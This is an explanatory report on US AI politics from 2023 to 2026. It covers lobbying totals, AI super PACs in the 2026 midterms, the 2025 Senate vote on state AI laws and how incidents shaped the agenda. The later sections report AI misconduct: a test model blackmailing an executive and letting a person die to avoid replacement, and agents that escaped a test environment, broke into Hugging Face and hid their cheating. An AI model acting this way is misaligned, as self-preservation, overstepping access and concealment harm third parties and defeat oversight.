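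OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* puts the first-quarter total for 11 technology companies and their trade associations at $20 million.

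The counts of lobbying spending don't fully agree. POGO's figures imply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) gives $3.17 million for OpenAI and Anthropic together and puts Nvidia below Anthropic, which makes a three-company total of $6.1 million unlikely. The counts probably differ because some include fees to outside lobbying firms and others don't.

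The totals also don't show how much companies spent on AI policy, or what they asked for. Meta's total, for example, includes its lobbying on children's safety, privacy and competition law. Lobbying reports list the subjects and bills that lobbyists discussed, but not which side they took. Anthropic, one of the three companies in the count, has asked Congress for regulation since 2023. So it can't be literally true that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", as Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, told POGO.

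Anyone can get a first meeting without paying for lobbyists, as Akash Wasil did by sending a mass email. But it takes money to employ people who return every week, know the aides by name and can comment on a draft the same afternoon. Lobbyists and other experts told the Financial Times that AI companies were building such a permanent presence in Washington.

### Fellows and draft bills

Outside groups can also pay the salaries of people who work in congressional offices. A fellowship typically funds someone with technical training for a year, giving the office an expert it could not otherwise afford. In October 2023, Politico reported that the foundation Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy was concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in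 Anthropic. That December, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies were helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through a scientific society.

Since staff suggest witnesses and draft questions, one well-placed fellow could affect a hearing more than a year of visits from lobbyists. But knowing who pays a fellow does not tell us what the fellow advised. The same caution applies whether the funder is a company or a safety foundation. A foundation has no product to sell, but it wants the law to reflect its beliefs, and the groups it supports need the danger from AI to seem serious to keep their funding.

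Outside groups can also draft all or part of a bill. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, published a complete model bill in April 2024. It would have required developers of the most capable AI to get a permit from a new federal agency. Congress did not pass it, and the center ran out of money in 2025. ControlAI got a little further in Britain, where 11 MPs co-sponsored the emergency-shutdown amendment it helped draft.

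Companies usually propose changes to other people's drafts, and they have more to offer because they know how the systems work. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials the year before, arguing that the European Union's AI Act should not treat its general-purpose systems as "high risk". The version that the European Parliament approved included some of OpenAI's proposed amendments. This is better evidence of influence than any spending total because we can compare the request with the resulting text, though the legislators may have had their own reasons for wanting the same words.

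### Stories against expert information

Whether a lawmaker reads a message may depend on its form, whoever sends it. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to test this on about 7,300 US state legislators. Each legislator received one of six emails, chosen at random, with an invitation to a webinar. Some emails told a story, such as the arrest of Robert Williams after facial recognition software wrongly identified him, or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others offered neutral facts and a fact sheet. A control group received only basic information about the think tank and a link to its website. The researchers recorded who clicked on the material and who registered for the webinar or attended it.

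Legislators who received a story were 30% more likely to engage than the control group. This is a relative increase, so if 10 in 100 members of the control group had clicked, 13 in 100 would have clicked after a story. Expert information worked about as well as the stories. Whether the email was about economic and geopolitical effects or social and ethical ones made no clear difference in either party. Legislators engaged more in states that had not yet passed a law on AI, and in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions.

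The control email said little about AI, so part of the 30% may come from giving people something interesting to click on. The comparison between stories and facts is less affected by this problem, because both kinds of email were about AI. But a click takes little attention, and it doesn't show that the legislator believed the email, that they remembered it a month later, or that anyone wrote a bill because of it. The experiment also took place a year before ChatGPT was released, when few legislators had heard much about AI.

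If the result holds in Congress, a group with a good story and no technical staff can get as much initial interest as a group of experts. That would help people who can describe a recognizable victim, such as the mother in Lindsey Graham's example whose child dies after bullying on an app. Campaigners who warn about extinction have no victims to point to yet, so they have to rely on analogies or on the names of famous scientists, as ControlAI's statement does.

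### Super PACs in the 2026 midterms

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Two networks of super PACs, each with a Democratic and a Republican arm, spent most of the AI money in the 2026 congressional elections. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes both. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state AI laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

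Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the network, on the condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections. That condition may matter less than it seems, because money for the network's other work can free up its remaining funds for campaigns.

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker that Stan cites. This is a lot for one industry but about 2% of the $3.69 billion in outside spending that Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* counts for those elections. AI companies, executives and investors had donated more than that, over $180 million, to super PACs and related groups by September 2026, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a critical study by a group that wants tighter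 campaign-finance rules.

The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI safety. He ran in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores finished second despite the larger spending in his favor, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said afterward that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

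After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close races. By Sledge's count in late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The main exception was South Carolina, where Leading the Future backed Senator Darline Graham, who had taken over her late brother Lindsey's seat in July. She said in a debate that the country needed to build data centers. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and put up a website under that name. Graham lost the seat, which Republicans normally hold easily.

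The table below lists the main races in which AI-focused groups spent money. The figures come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, except those for the New York primary, which come from Stan. Reported totals for Graham range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million.

| Race | AI-focused spending | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Public First, about $15 million for Bores; Leading the Future, over $8.1 million against him | Bores lost |
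| South Carolina Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Colorado 8th District | You Can Push Back, $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in the primary; Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Rutinel won |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
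| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won |

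You Can Push Back focuses mainly on AI regulation, and the Guardrails Alliance wants stronger rules. The Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, also spent smaller sums on a candidate in Iowa, and AI money backed the Republican in Kansas. Both candidates lost.

These results are weak evidence of which AI policy voters preferred. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress. A Republican backed by AI money was likely to do badly for the same reasons as other Republicans. Leading the Future and Public First both backed losing candidates; Public First's lost in Alabama and in the New York primary. Voters also heard more about data centers than about the frontier AI rules that divide the two networks. For instance, Senator-elect Sherrod Brown of Ohio told supporters "I do not work for data centers" in a victory speech included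 in *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026).

### Do companies gain from talk of extinction?

Some people suspect that AI companies talk about human extinction to distract lawmakers from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and fraud. On this view, lawmakers who are worried about superhuman machines give less attention to questions such as who owns the songs in training data, and talk of extinction also helps sell AI by making it sound powerful. AI researchers such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender have made versions of this argument. Others suspect the opposite, that companies play down the risk of extinction because lawmakers who took it seriously would regulate them severely.

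Leach argues that companies draw attention away from present harms by promising future benefits. The testimony she quotes fits this explanation better than the claim that companies use extinction as a distraction. None of the three ideas she found in company testimony is about extinction. If companies were using extinction this way, their executives should have raised it when senators asked about present harms. Altman did the reverse in May 2023, when Blumenthal quoted him on extinction and he talked about jobs.

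The July 2023 hearing is better evidence for the distraction argument, because Blumenthal's questions about superhuman AI replaced questions about jobs. But the two academics on the panel talked about losing control of AI at least as much as Amodei did, and Blumenthal's colleagues kept asking about present harms. If anyone was trying to keep those harms off the agenda, any success was brief, since one of the subcommittee's next four hearings was about journalism and another was about faked election material.

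Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran a more direct test with the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They showed headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits to 10,800 people across three survey experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. But each senator has only a few minutes in a hearing, so questions about extinction could still displace questions about present harms, even if they don't change senators' beliefs about those harms.

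The suspicion that companies play down the risk of extinction fits OpenAI fairly well. Altman wrote about that risk in 2015, avoided it under oath in 2023, and by 2025 was asking senators not to slow American companies down. OpenAI's president then helped fund the campaign against Bores, whose law deals with severe harms from frontier AI. People who thought fear of catastrophe was good for their business would have had little reason to spend millions opposing him. These actions are also consistent with a sincere belief that the danger is smaller or further off than it once seemed, or that rules like Bores's would not reduce it.

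Anthropic doesn't fit the distraction argument. Amodei told senators about biological weapons in July 2023 and asked for restraints by 2025 or 2026, and the company has since funded Public First, which campaigns for AI rules. A company that wanted no rules at all would be unlikely to do that. Supporters of the argument could still reasonably suspect Anthropic's motives, because the safety tests it wants would cost it little, since it already runs them, while a strict copyright law could cost it a great deal. AI companies disagree with one another, so any claim about how "the industry" uses extinction talk is likely to be wrong about at least one of the largest of them.

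### Why spending does not prove influence

A super PAC can have a perfect record without changing any election or vote if it backs only candidates who already agree with it and are certain to win. Something similar happened with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that the AI networks took as their model. Fairshake told a newsletter that its candidates had won about 92% of their races. By White's count in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), its side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

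Lobbying spending can also be a response to political trouble. POGO links the rise in lobbying to criticism of AI from both parties and to the prospect of regulation, with at least 99 AI bills before Congress. Lobbying and the number of AI bills have both risen, but that doesn't mean lobbyists caused the bills.

Lost races don't prove that the money had no effect. A super PAC can influence members by frightening them, and it doesn't have to spend anything if everyone believes the threat. Leading the Future had $34 million on hand in late October, according to Bot Mutiny. If a senator drops an AI bill because that money might go to her opponent, that influence won't appear in any filing. But the threat depends on the super PAC's reputation. After crypto groups helped to remove Sherrod Brown from the Senate in 2024, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said that being anti-crypto was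 a good way to end a career. Brown won again in 2026 despite $64 million in crypto spending, so members now have less reason to be afraid. Altman himself said in October 2026 that AI money in politics was clearly not working, as Stan reports.

Money probably affects some decisions, as the list experiment on congressional aides suggested. Showing that it changed a particular decision about AI is difficult, because that requires a specific request from the companies, a public vote on it, and some idea of how members would have voted without the money.

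The companies' request for preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on AI, comes closest to meeting these conditions. The Senate voted on a version of it in the summer of 2025, before Leading the Future launched that August. The group's campaign spending therefore cannot have influenced the vote and may partly be a response to it.

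## The 2025 Senate vote on state AI laws

States were writing AI laws while Congress held hearings on the subject. By mid-May 2025, legislators in 45 states had considered nearly 600 AI bills that year, according to an advocacy group's count in The Markup (2025). Companies that sell the same software in every state did not want to obey fifty sets of rules. The year before, Adam Thierer of R Street had suggested that Congress could prevent this by forbidding the states to regulate AI for some years, according to the news agency AP.

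Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, put a moratorium of this kind into President Trump's tax and spending bill. For ten years, it would have barred state and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI, with a few exceptions, according to the text quoted by the law firm DLA Piper. Guthrie's committee approved the bill 30–24 along party lines, and the House passed it. Unlike most preemption, the moratorium would have blocked state laws without setting any federal rules.

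### How the ban came to depend on broadband money

The Senate planned to pass the bill by reconciliation, a procedure that needs a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Under the Byrd rule, everything in such a bill must directly affect the budget, and a ban on state AI laws does not. So Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition on federal money (The Texas Tribune, 2025). States that regulated AI would lose access to funds from a program that pays for internet connections.

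How much money states would lose was in dispute until the end. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Cruz's first version put the program's whole $42 billion at stake, while a revision in late June covered only a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Split evenly, the new fund would have given each state $10 million, which a large state could easily turn down. Utah, which already had AI laws, had been allotted $317 million from the original program, according to a critical analysis on the Senate Commerce Committee's website. The analysis found that the draft it covered would require every state to certify compliance, even those that wanted none of the new money.

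Cruz's office called the new fund optional. But even after the revision, Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, treated what would happen to the older money as a pressing legal question. Tying the moratorium to the grants satisfied the Senate's parliamentarian, but it gave governors with no interest in AI a reason to read the clause. Axios (2025) concluded that the approach had backfired.

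### The arguments over a single national rule

A company usually develops an AI model once and sells it everywhere, so a strict California law can determine what Texans can buy, even though they have no vote in California. Cruz argued that the United States has a national marketplace and could not beat China with "50 contradictory standards in 50 states" (PolitiQuote, *There is no way for AI to develop reasonably*). He expected cities to add their own rules.

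Small companies have the strongest case that differing state laws hurt them, since a large company can afford lawyers for every state. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, a startup group called the cost of complying with many sets of rules a complete barrier to entry. Manufacturers, retailers and the US Chamber of Commerce also backed the moratorium, so its supporters included many companies that use AI but don't develop it. Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, said state privacy laws differ but share enough concepts to be "manageable", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He doubted that AI laws would fit together as well, and said some state bills dealt with questions of national security.

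These are good arguments for a federal law, but the moratorium contained no federal standards. Its supporters replied that a pause would give Congress time to write some. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a paper from the liberal Center for American Progress, Alvarez (2025) answers that large technology companies had opposed federal privacy bills that would have overridden state laws. If they did the same with AI, the states would be waiting for a law that the companies were helping to block. A ten-year pause is also very long for this field. Alvarez notes that large language models did not exist ten years earlier.

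Microsoft and Meta made the moratorium their top priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), and White House technology advisers supported it. But AP reports that some technology companies joined Democrats, the conservative Heritage Foundation and children's safety groups in opposing it.

### From June 26 to July 1

On June 26, groups representing states, cities and counties expressed "strong opposition" to the moratorium in a letter to congressional leaders, published by NASCIO (2025), the association of state chief information officers. That day Axios also reported that Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the moratorium's most vocal Republican critic, had privately offered Cruz a compromise. She would accept a moratorium of two years instead of ten if it exempted existing state AI laws.

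Blackburn most wanted to save Tennessee's ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness Voice and Image Security), which Governor Bill Lee signed in March 2024. It makes people liable for using AI to copy someone's voice or likeness without permission. PYMNTS, a business news site, describes it as the first state law to protect performers from AI impersonation. Blackburn had already asked Altman about songwriters' rights in 2023. Cruz insisted that his text did not affect the ELVIS Act "in any way", Privacy Daily (2025) reported. Senator Lindsey Graham told the same outlet that he wanted uniform rules but was waiting to see whether Cruz and Blackburn could settle the matter.

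On Friday, seventeen Republican governors (2025), including Lee, asked Congress to remove the moratorium from a bill they otherwise praised. They objected that Congress was "burying" it there without a thoughtful public debate. Their states had elected 32 of the Senate's 53 Republicans, including the majority leader, John Thune of South Dakota, so most Republican senators now had a governor of their own party asking them to vote against the technology companies. Republican state legislators were making the same request. Doug Fiefia of Utah, who had spent five years at Google, called a decade "a lifetime in technology", according to Pluribus News.

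Blackburn and Cruz announced a deal on Sunday, June 29. The pause would last five years, and states could keep laws on child safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses, provided those laws did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Before midnight, Arnold and Bullock (2025) pointed out in another commentary titled *The AI Moratorium* that a law against copying voices with AI burdens AI companies and hardly anyone else. The exemption would therefore probably fail to protect the ELVIS Act, the law it had been written for, and companies could test the question in court.

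The R Street Institute, Thierer's think tank, still thought the deal worth taking (*The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*). Advocacy groups attacked the loophole, and on Monday night Blackburn withdrew from the deal. In a statement quoted in Hendrix (2025), *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*, she said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". She feared that technology companies would keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". She wanted Congress to pass her Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law first, and described both as laws that would override state ones, so she did not oppose preemption itself.

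Blackburn then joined Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in offering an amendment to remove the whole section. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025) lists the result of vote 363 as 99 to 1. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against the amendment. The *Digest* dates the vote June 30 because the session ran through the night, though news reports put it early on July 1. It also shows that Cruz withdrew an amendment he had offered for Blackburn, evidently their compromise, so the text that senators removed was still the ten-year version.

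### Was it really 99 to 1?

The moratorium may have come within one vote of surviving, despite the lopsided total. Striking it took a simple majority, so the 47 members of the Democratic caucus, who all voted to strike it, needed four Republicans. Besides Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had worked to block the provision, according to Fox News, and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska cosponsored Blackburn's amendment (Congressional Record, 2025). Those four bring the count to 51. If Blackburn had stuck to her deal, the vote would have been 50 to 50, and an amendment fails on a tie.

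This count includes only Republicans whose opposition was on record, and others may have been ready to join them. It helps explain why the result flipped within a day. Once the provision was certain to lose, a Republican had nothing to gain by defending it in a recorded vote. Cruz himself urged colleagues to remove it and voted with the 99. Alvarez, who opposed the moratorium, writes that it failed because of its drafting and the reconciliation rules, not because nearly every senator objects to overriding state AI laws. Her judgment is more credible because the opposite conclusion would have helped her side more.

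### Defense bill, executive order and the 2026 drafts

Supporters tried again within five months. In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes, and this time Trump publicly supported it. Thirty-six state attorneys general from both parties objected in a letter on November 25, according to NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025). Congressional leaders left preemption out of the bill. Hawley welcomed the decision but agreed that Congress should create a single standard, and suggested starting with a ban on chatbots for minors.

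Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025. According to AP's summary, it directs the administration to list objectionable state laws for the attorney general to challenge, and states with such laws could lose broadband funding. The order revived the threat that had helped defeat Cruz's plan, this time without needing a vote. But a president can't repeal a state law by order, so the order's effect depends on what courts decide and how much states fear losing their grants. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC was still contesting the administration's efforts a year later.

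In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the year's most serious proposal, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of the leading AI companies twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates opposed it. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. Few opponents of the original ten-year freeze were satisfied with the shorter one, even with federal rules added.

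Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that dozens of AI bills were pending in both chambers by September. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found members more willing to regulate AI but warned that regulation might take a while. After the Democrats' victory in November, Smith (2026) wrote in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that he expected the differences between states to continue, though possibly alongside a federal standard. Outside reconciliation, preemption needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a united minority party can block it alone. Its failures since July 2025 are therefore weaker evidence of public pressure than the first one was.

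### Voters, musicians or governors?

Companies that spend millions of dollars a quarter on lobbying lost a vote they badly wanted to win, but the result was not simply a victory of constituents over the industry. Officials and organized groups wrote the letters, and the local chambers of commerce on the other side were constituents too.

Polls can't easily settle what ordinary voters wanted, because answers depend so much on the wording. "Should there be one national standard for AI instead of fifty?" and "Should Congress stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years?" could both describe the moratorium, and the same person might well answer yes to the first and no to the second. Politicians' answers depend on the question too. Every Democrat in the US Senate voted to strike the moratorium, but in the March 2026 poll of Ohio legislators, far more Democrats wanted the federal government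 to regulate AI than wanted the states to. The Ohio question was about who should make the rules, which is different from whether states should stop enforcing theirs before there were federal rules to replace them. A poll from either camp is worth little unless it is published with its wording and the name of its funder.

The music industry clearly mattered to Blackburn, who may have held the deciding vote. In Tennessee it also prevailed over the local technology industry. The Technology Councils of North America, an association of groups like the Nashville council she visited in 2023, supported the moratorium. Her willingness to accept a two-year pause suggests that she would have let other states' future laws lapse in return for solid protection of Tennessee's. But a music exemption would not have satisfied Hawley or the governors of Idaho and Wyoming, and her vote could not have decided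 the outcome without other Republicans.

State officials' defense of their own powers explains more of the opposition. They objected to the ten-year ban in June and to its successor in November, after both the terms and the bill had changed. In *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), a release from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, Tennessee's attorney general praised her commitment to states as a check on powerful corporations and did not mention music. Many state officials also had broadband funding to protect, so their motives were mixed. Most likely, governors and attorneys general made it politically safe for Republicans to oppose the White House and the largest technology companies, and a dispute over performers' voices then determined which night the moratorium was defeated.

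Senators could vote on the moratorium without agreeing on how much AI would change. The governors expected it to "significantly alter our industries, jobs, and ways of life" and wanted states to be free to respond. The Consumer Technology Association wanted to keep states from regulating AI, which it called the most important technology of our time. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia wrote in a post quoted by AP that she opposed the moratorium because nobody can tell what AI will be able to do within a decade.

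## How warnings and incidents changed the agenda in 2025 and 2026

The fight over state AI laws began when a committee chair put a clause in a bill, but Congress also takes up subjects because of events that no member planned, such as an accident or a public warning. A *focusing event* is a sudden, widely reported event that moves a subject up the political agenda. The political scientist John Kingdon made the term familiar in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after interviewing people in and around the federal government about health and transportation. He found that a plane crash or a bridge collapse rarely changed the agenda by itself. It had more effect if it confirmed a worry that officials already had, or followed several similar events. He also noticed that people who want a certain law keep a proposal ready and bring it out when a suitable problem gets attention,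 so a bill that appears a week after a disaster may be years old.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland narrowed the definition of a focusing event so that he could test it on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The events he counts are sudden and fairly rare. They harm a particular place or group, or suggest that worse harm is possible, and the public learns of them about as soon as officials do. A standard example is the Exxon Valdez tanker spill off Alaska in March 1989. Congress had failed for more than a decade to agree on an oil pollution law, and it passed one in August 1990.

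Most of the AI events below were less visible than an oil spill. Some were experiments, and one was a researcher quitting his job. Lawmakers can learn something from such an event that they could not have known a month earlier, or the event can publicize older information. Their responses also need to be sorted into attention and action, and a senator's demand for urgent action is so far only attention.

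### China as the way in, June 2025

On June 25, 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which studies competition with the party, held a hearing on AI. No accident prompted the hearing, and the closest thing to a triggering event was DeepSeek, a Chinese model that rivaled ChatGPT and that the committee had investigated earlier that year. One witness, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, called DeepSeek "our Sputnik moment". The official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), records fourteen members asking questions, mostly about computer chips, energy and how to stay ahead.

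The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, opened with a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight machines that have escaped their control. He said that the machines were a form of AGI, that China was trying to dominate AGI, and that this nightmare should wake Congress up. The fear of machines escaping human control doesn't fit very well with the fear of Chinese dominance, since the Chinese government couldn't control such machines either. Krishnamoorthi added that companies should not release any AI, American or Chinese, until they know it is safe.

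Beall told the committee that the United States was in an ordinary race with China for commercial and military advantage, and in a separate race toward superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a test in which the company told its newest model that it would soon be replaced and gave it emails showing that the fictional executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs, the model tried to blackmail the executive. Clark stressed that the situation was extreme and that nobody had seen this in the real world.

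Representative Jill Tokuda of Hawaii addressed the danger most directly, asking whether China or Russia might lose control of their own AI. She also asked whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. She had run out of time, so she asked for written answers, and nobody replied aloud.

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said he understood that AI systems would soon do their own research and development, sometimes in ways people can't control. He asked how the United States could benefit from this while keeping China from doing the same, and which red line the Chinese must not cross. Beall answered that the danger begins when an AI system in any country can build its own successors. Moran absolutely agreed, and then said that the United States had to win the race.

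Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". He asked whether it mattered where companies put their data centers, and whether too much concern for safety would slow the country down. Clark replied that seat belts and airbags had helped sell cars, and Johnson said he wanted to believe that.

Four of the fourteen members (Krishnamoorthi, Tokuda, Moran and Neal Dunn of Florida) asked about AI acting against the people in charge of it. Dunn asked whether he should worry about the blackmail. Clark said no, because American companies look for such behavior and publish what they find. "I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn said. Two years earlier, Blumenthal had turned a sentence about extinction into a question about jobs. The committees and witnesses were different, so this comparison is only a rough sign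 of change.

Members learned some new information from the experiments. Krishnamoorthi asked about one that Anthropic had published the week before, in which a model let a fictional person die to avoid being replaced. But the bill that he and the committee's chair introduced that day had little to do with these results. It would stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian AI. He was still working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to follow human values and obey the laws that apply to people.

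Rivalry with China thus gave members of both parties a reason to listen to testimony about superintelligence and a ready response, which was to develop AI faster.

### Mythos and the April 2026 roundtable

In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company let only selected customers use it. Lawmakers had been hearing since 2023 that AI might help hackers, but no company had turned away paying customers for that reason before, and this made the warning harder to dismiss.

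On April 16 a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with AI executives and academics. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report reprinted by Rep. Dave Min's office, describes many of the members as openly worried about Mythos. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, did not think AI would kill us, but he wanted the government to invest heavily in safety research.

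Most of the other members brought up their own subjects. James Walkinshaw of Virginia worried that federal workers might be giving sensitive data to chatbots, and William Timmons of South Carolina asked about pornographic images that use a real person's likeness. John McGuire of Virginia feared that a military AI might refuse on moral grounds to let troops use lethal force. Yassamin Ansari of Arizona raised the use of AI in the war with Iran. Eric Burlison of Missouri, one of the roughly 20 members whom the language-model search had counted as taking AGI seriously, compared a factory's use of AI to *Star Trek* and asked what districts could do to attract AI companies.

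A roundtable can't approve a bill, so this one could at most draw attention, and it had to compete with the war and a dispute over surveillance powers. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to set sensible rules and imagined "the house is on fire" ten years later. The 269-page Obernolte-Trahan draft came out two months after the roundtable. A draft that long probably took more than two months to write, so Mythos is unlikely to have prompted it, though it may have helped the sponsors find an audience.

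### The July break-in and the September resignation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing a large group of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. More than a thousand of them escaped the test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share models and code. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that they were looking for answers to their assignment. They acknowledged to one another that this cheating went against their instructions, and they tried to hide it. Anthropic reported a similar scare, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026).

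The break-in meets most of Birkland's conditions. It was sudden, it harmed an identifiable company, and it suggested that more capable agents could do worse. But it doesn't fit well with the condition that everyone finds out at the same time. An oil company can't decide when people notice an oil slick, but the public learned what OpenAI's agents had done partly because OpenAI disclosed it. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies complained that AI companies had not been fully transparent about such incidents.

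On September 3, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill to pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. Sanders cited the break-in. The same day, OpenAI released a model called Astra, which the company's president said might be powerful enough to count as AGI.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit Anthropic on September 8 after four months and gave up his shares. He wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Several Anthropic employees publicly agreed. One of them, Evan Hubinger, wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). That Saturday, Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk said within hours that they agreed.

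Lawmakers learned from Coxon that staff at a leading company held this belief strongly enough to state it under their own names, and that one of them had faced consequences for doing so. They learned little about AI itself, since Altman had published much the same fear in 2015 and Beall had told a House committee about it in 2025.

The break-in revealed far more about what AI systems do than Coxon's post did, yet Axios dates the frenzy in Congress to the post. Congress was still in summer recess when he quit, and members responded anyway, so the recess doesn't explain the difference. A short, frightening claim from one person is easy to quote and to answer. More importantly, members could connect his claim to the break-in, which had just happened. This is close to Kingdon's account, in which events that confirm one another have more effect than any of them would alone. Without the break-in,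 Coxon might have received about as much attention from Congress as earlier researchers who issued warnings when they left AI companies.

### Alarm in both parties, suspicion among Republicans

Within three days, dozens of members, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Schumer demanded a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of frontier AI, China's access to chips and the threat of AI-aided cyberattacks. Sanders planned a closed briefing with speakers including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and a researcher who had helped investigate the break-in (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

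Some Democrats privately disagreed. The senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender, on condition of anonymity, that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. This is one of the few statements from that month about what a member believed rather than what a member wanted done.

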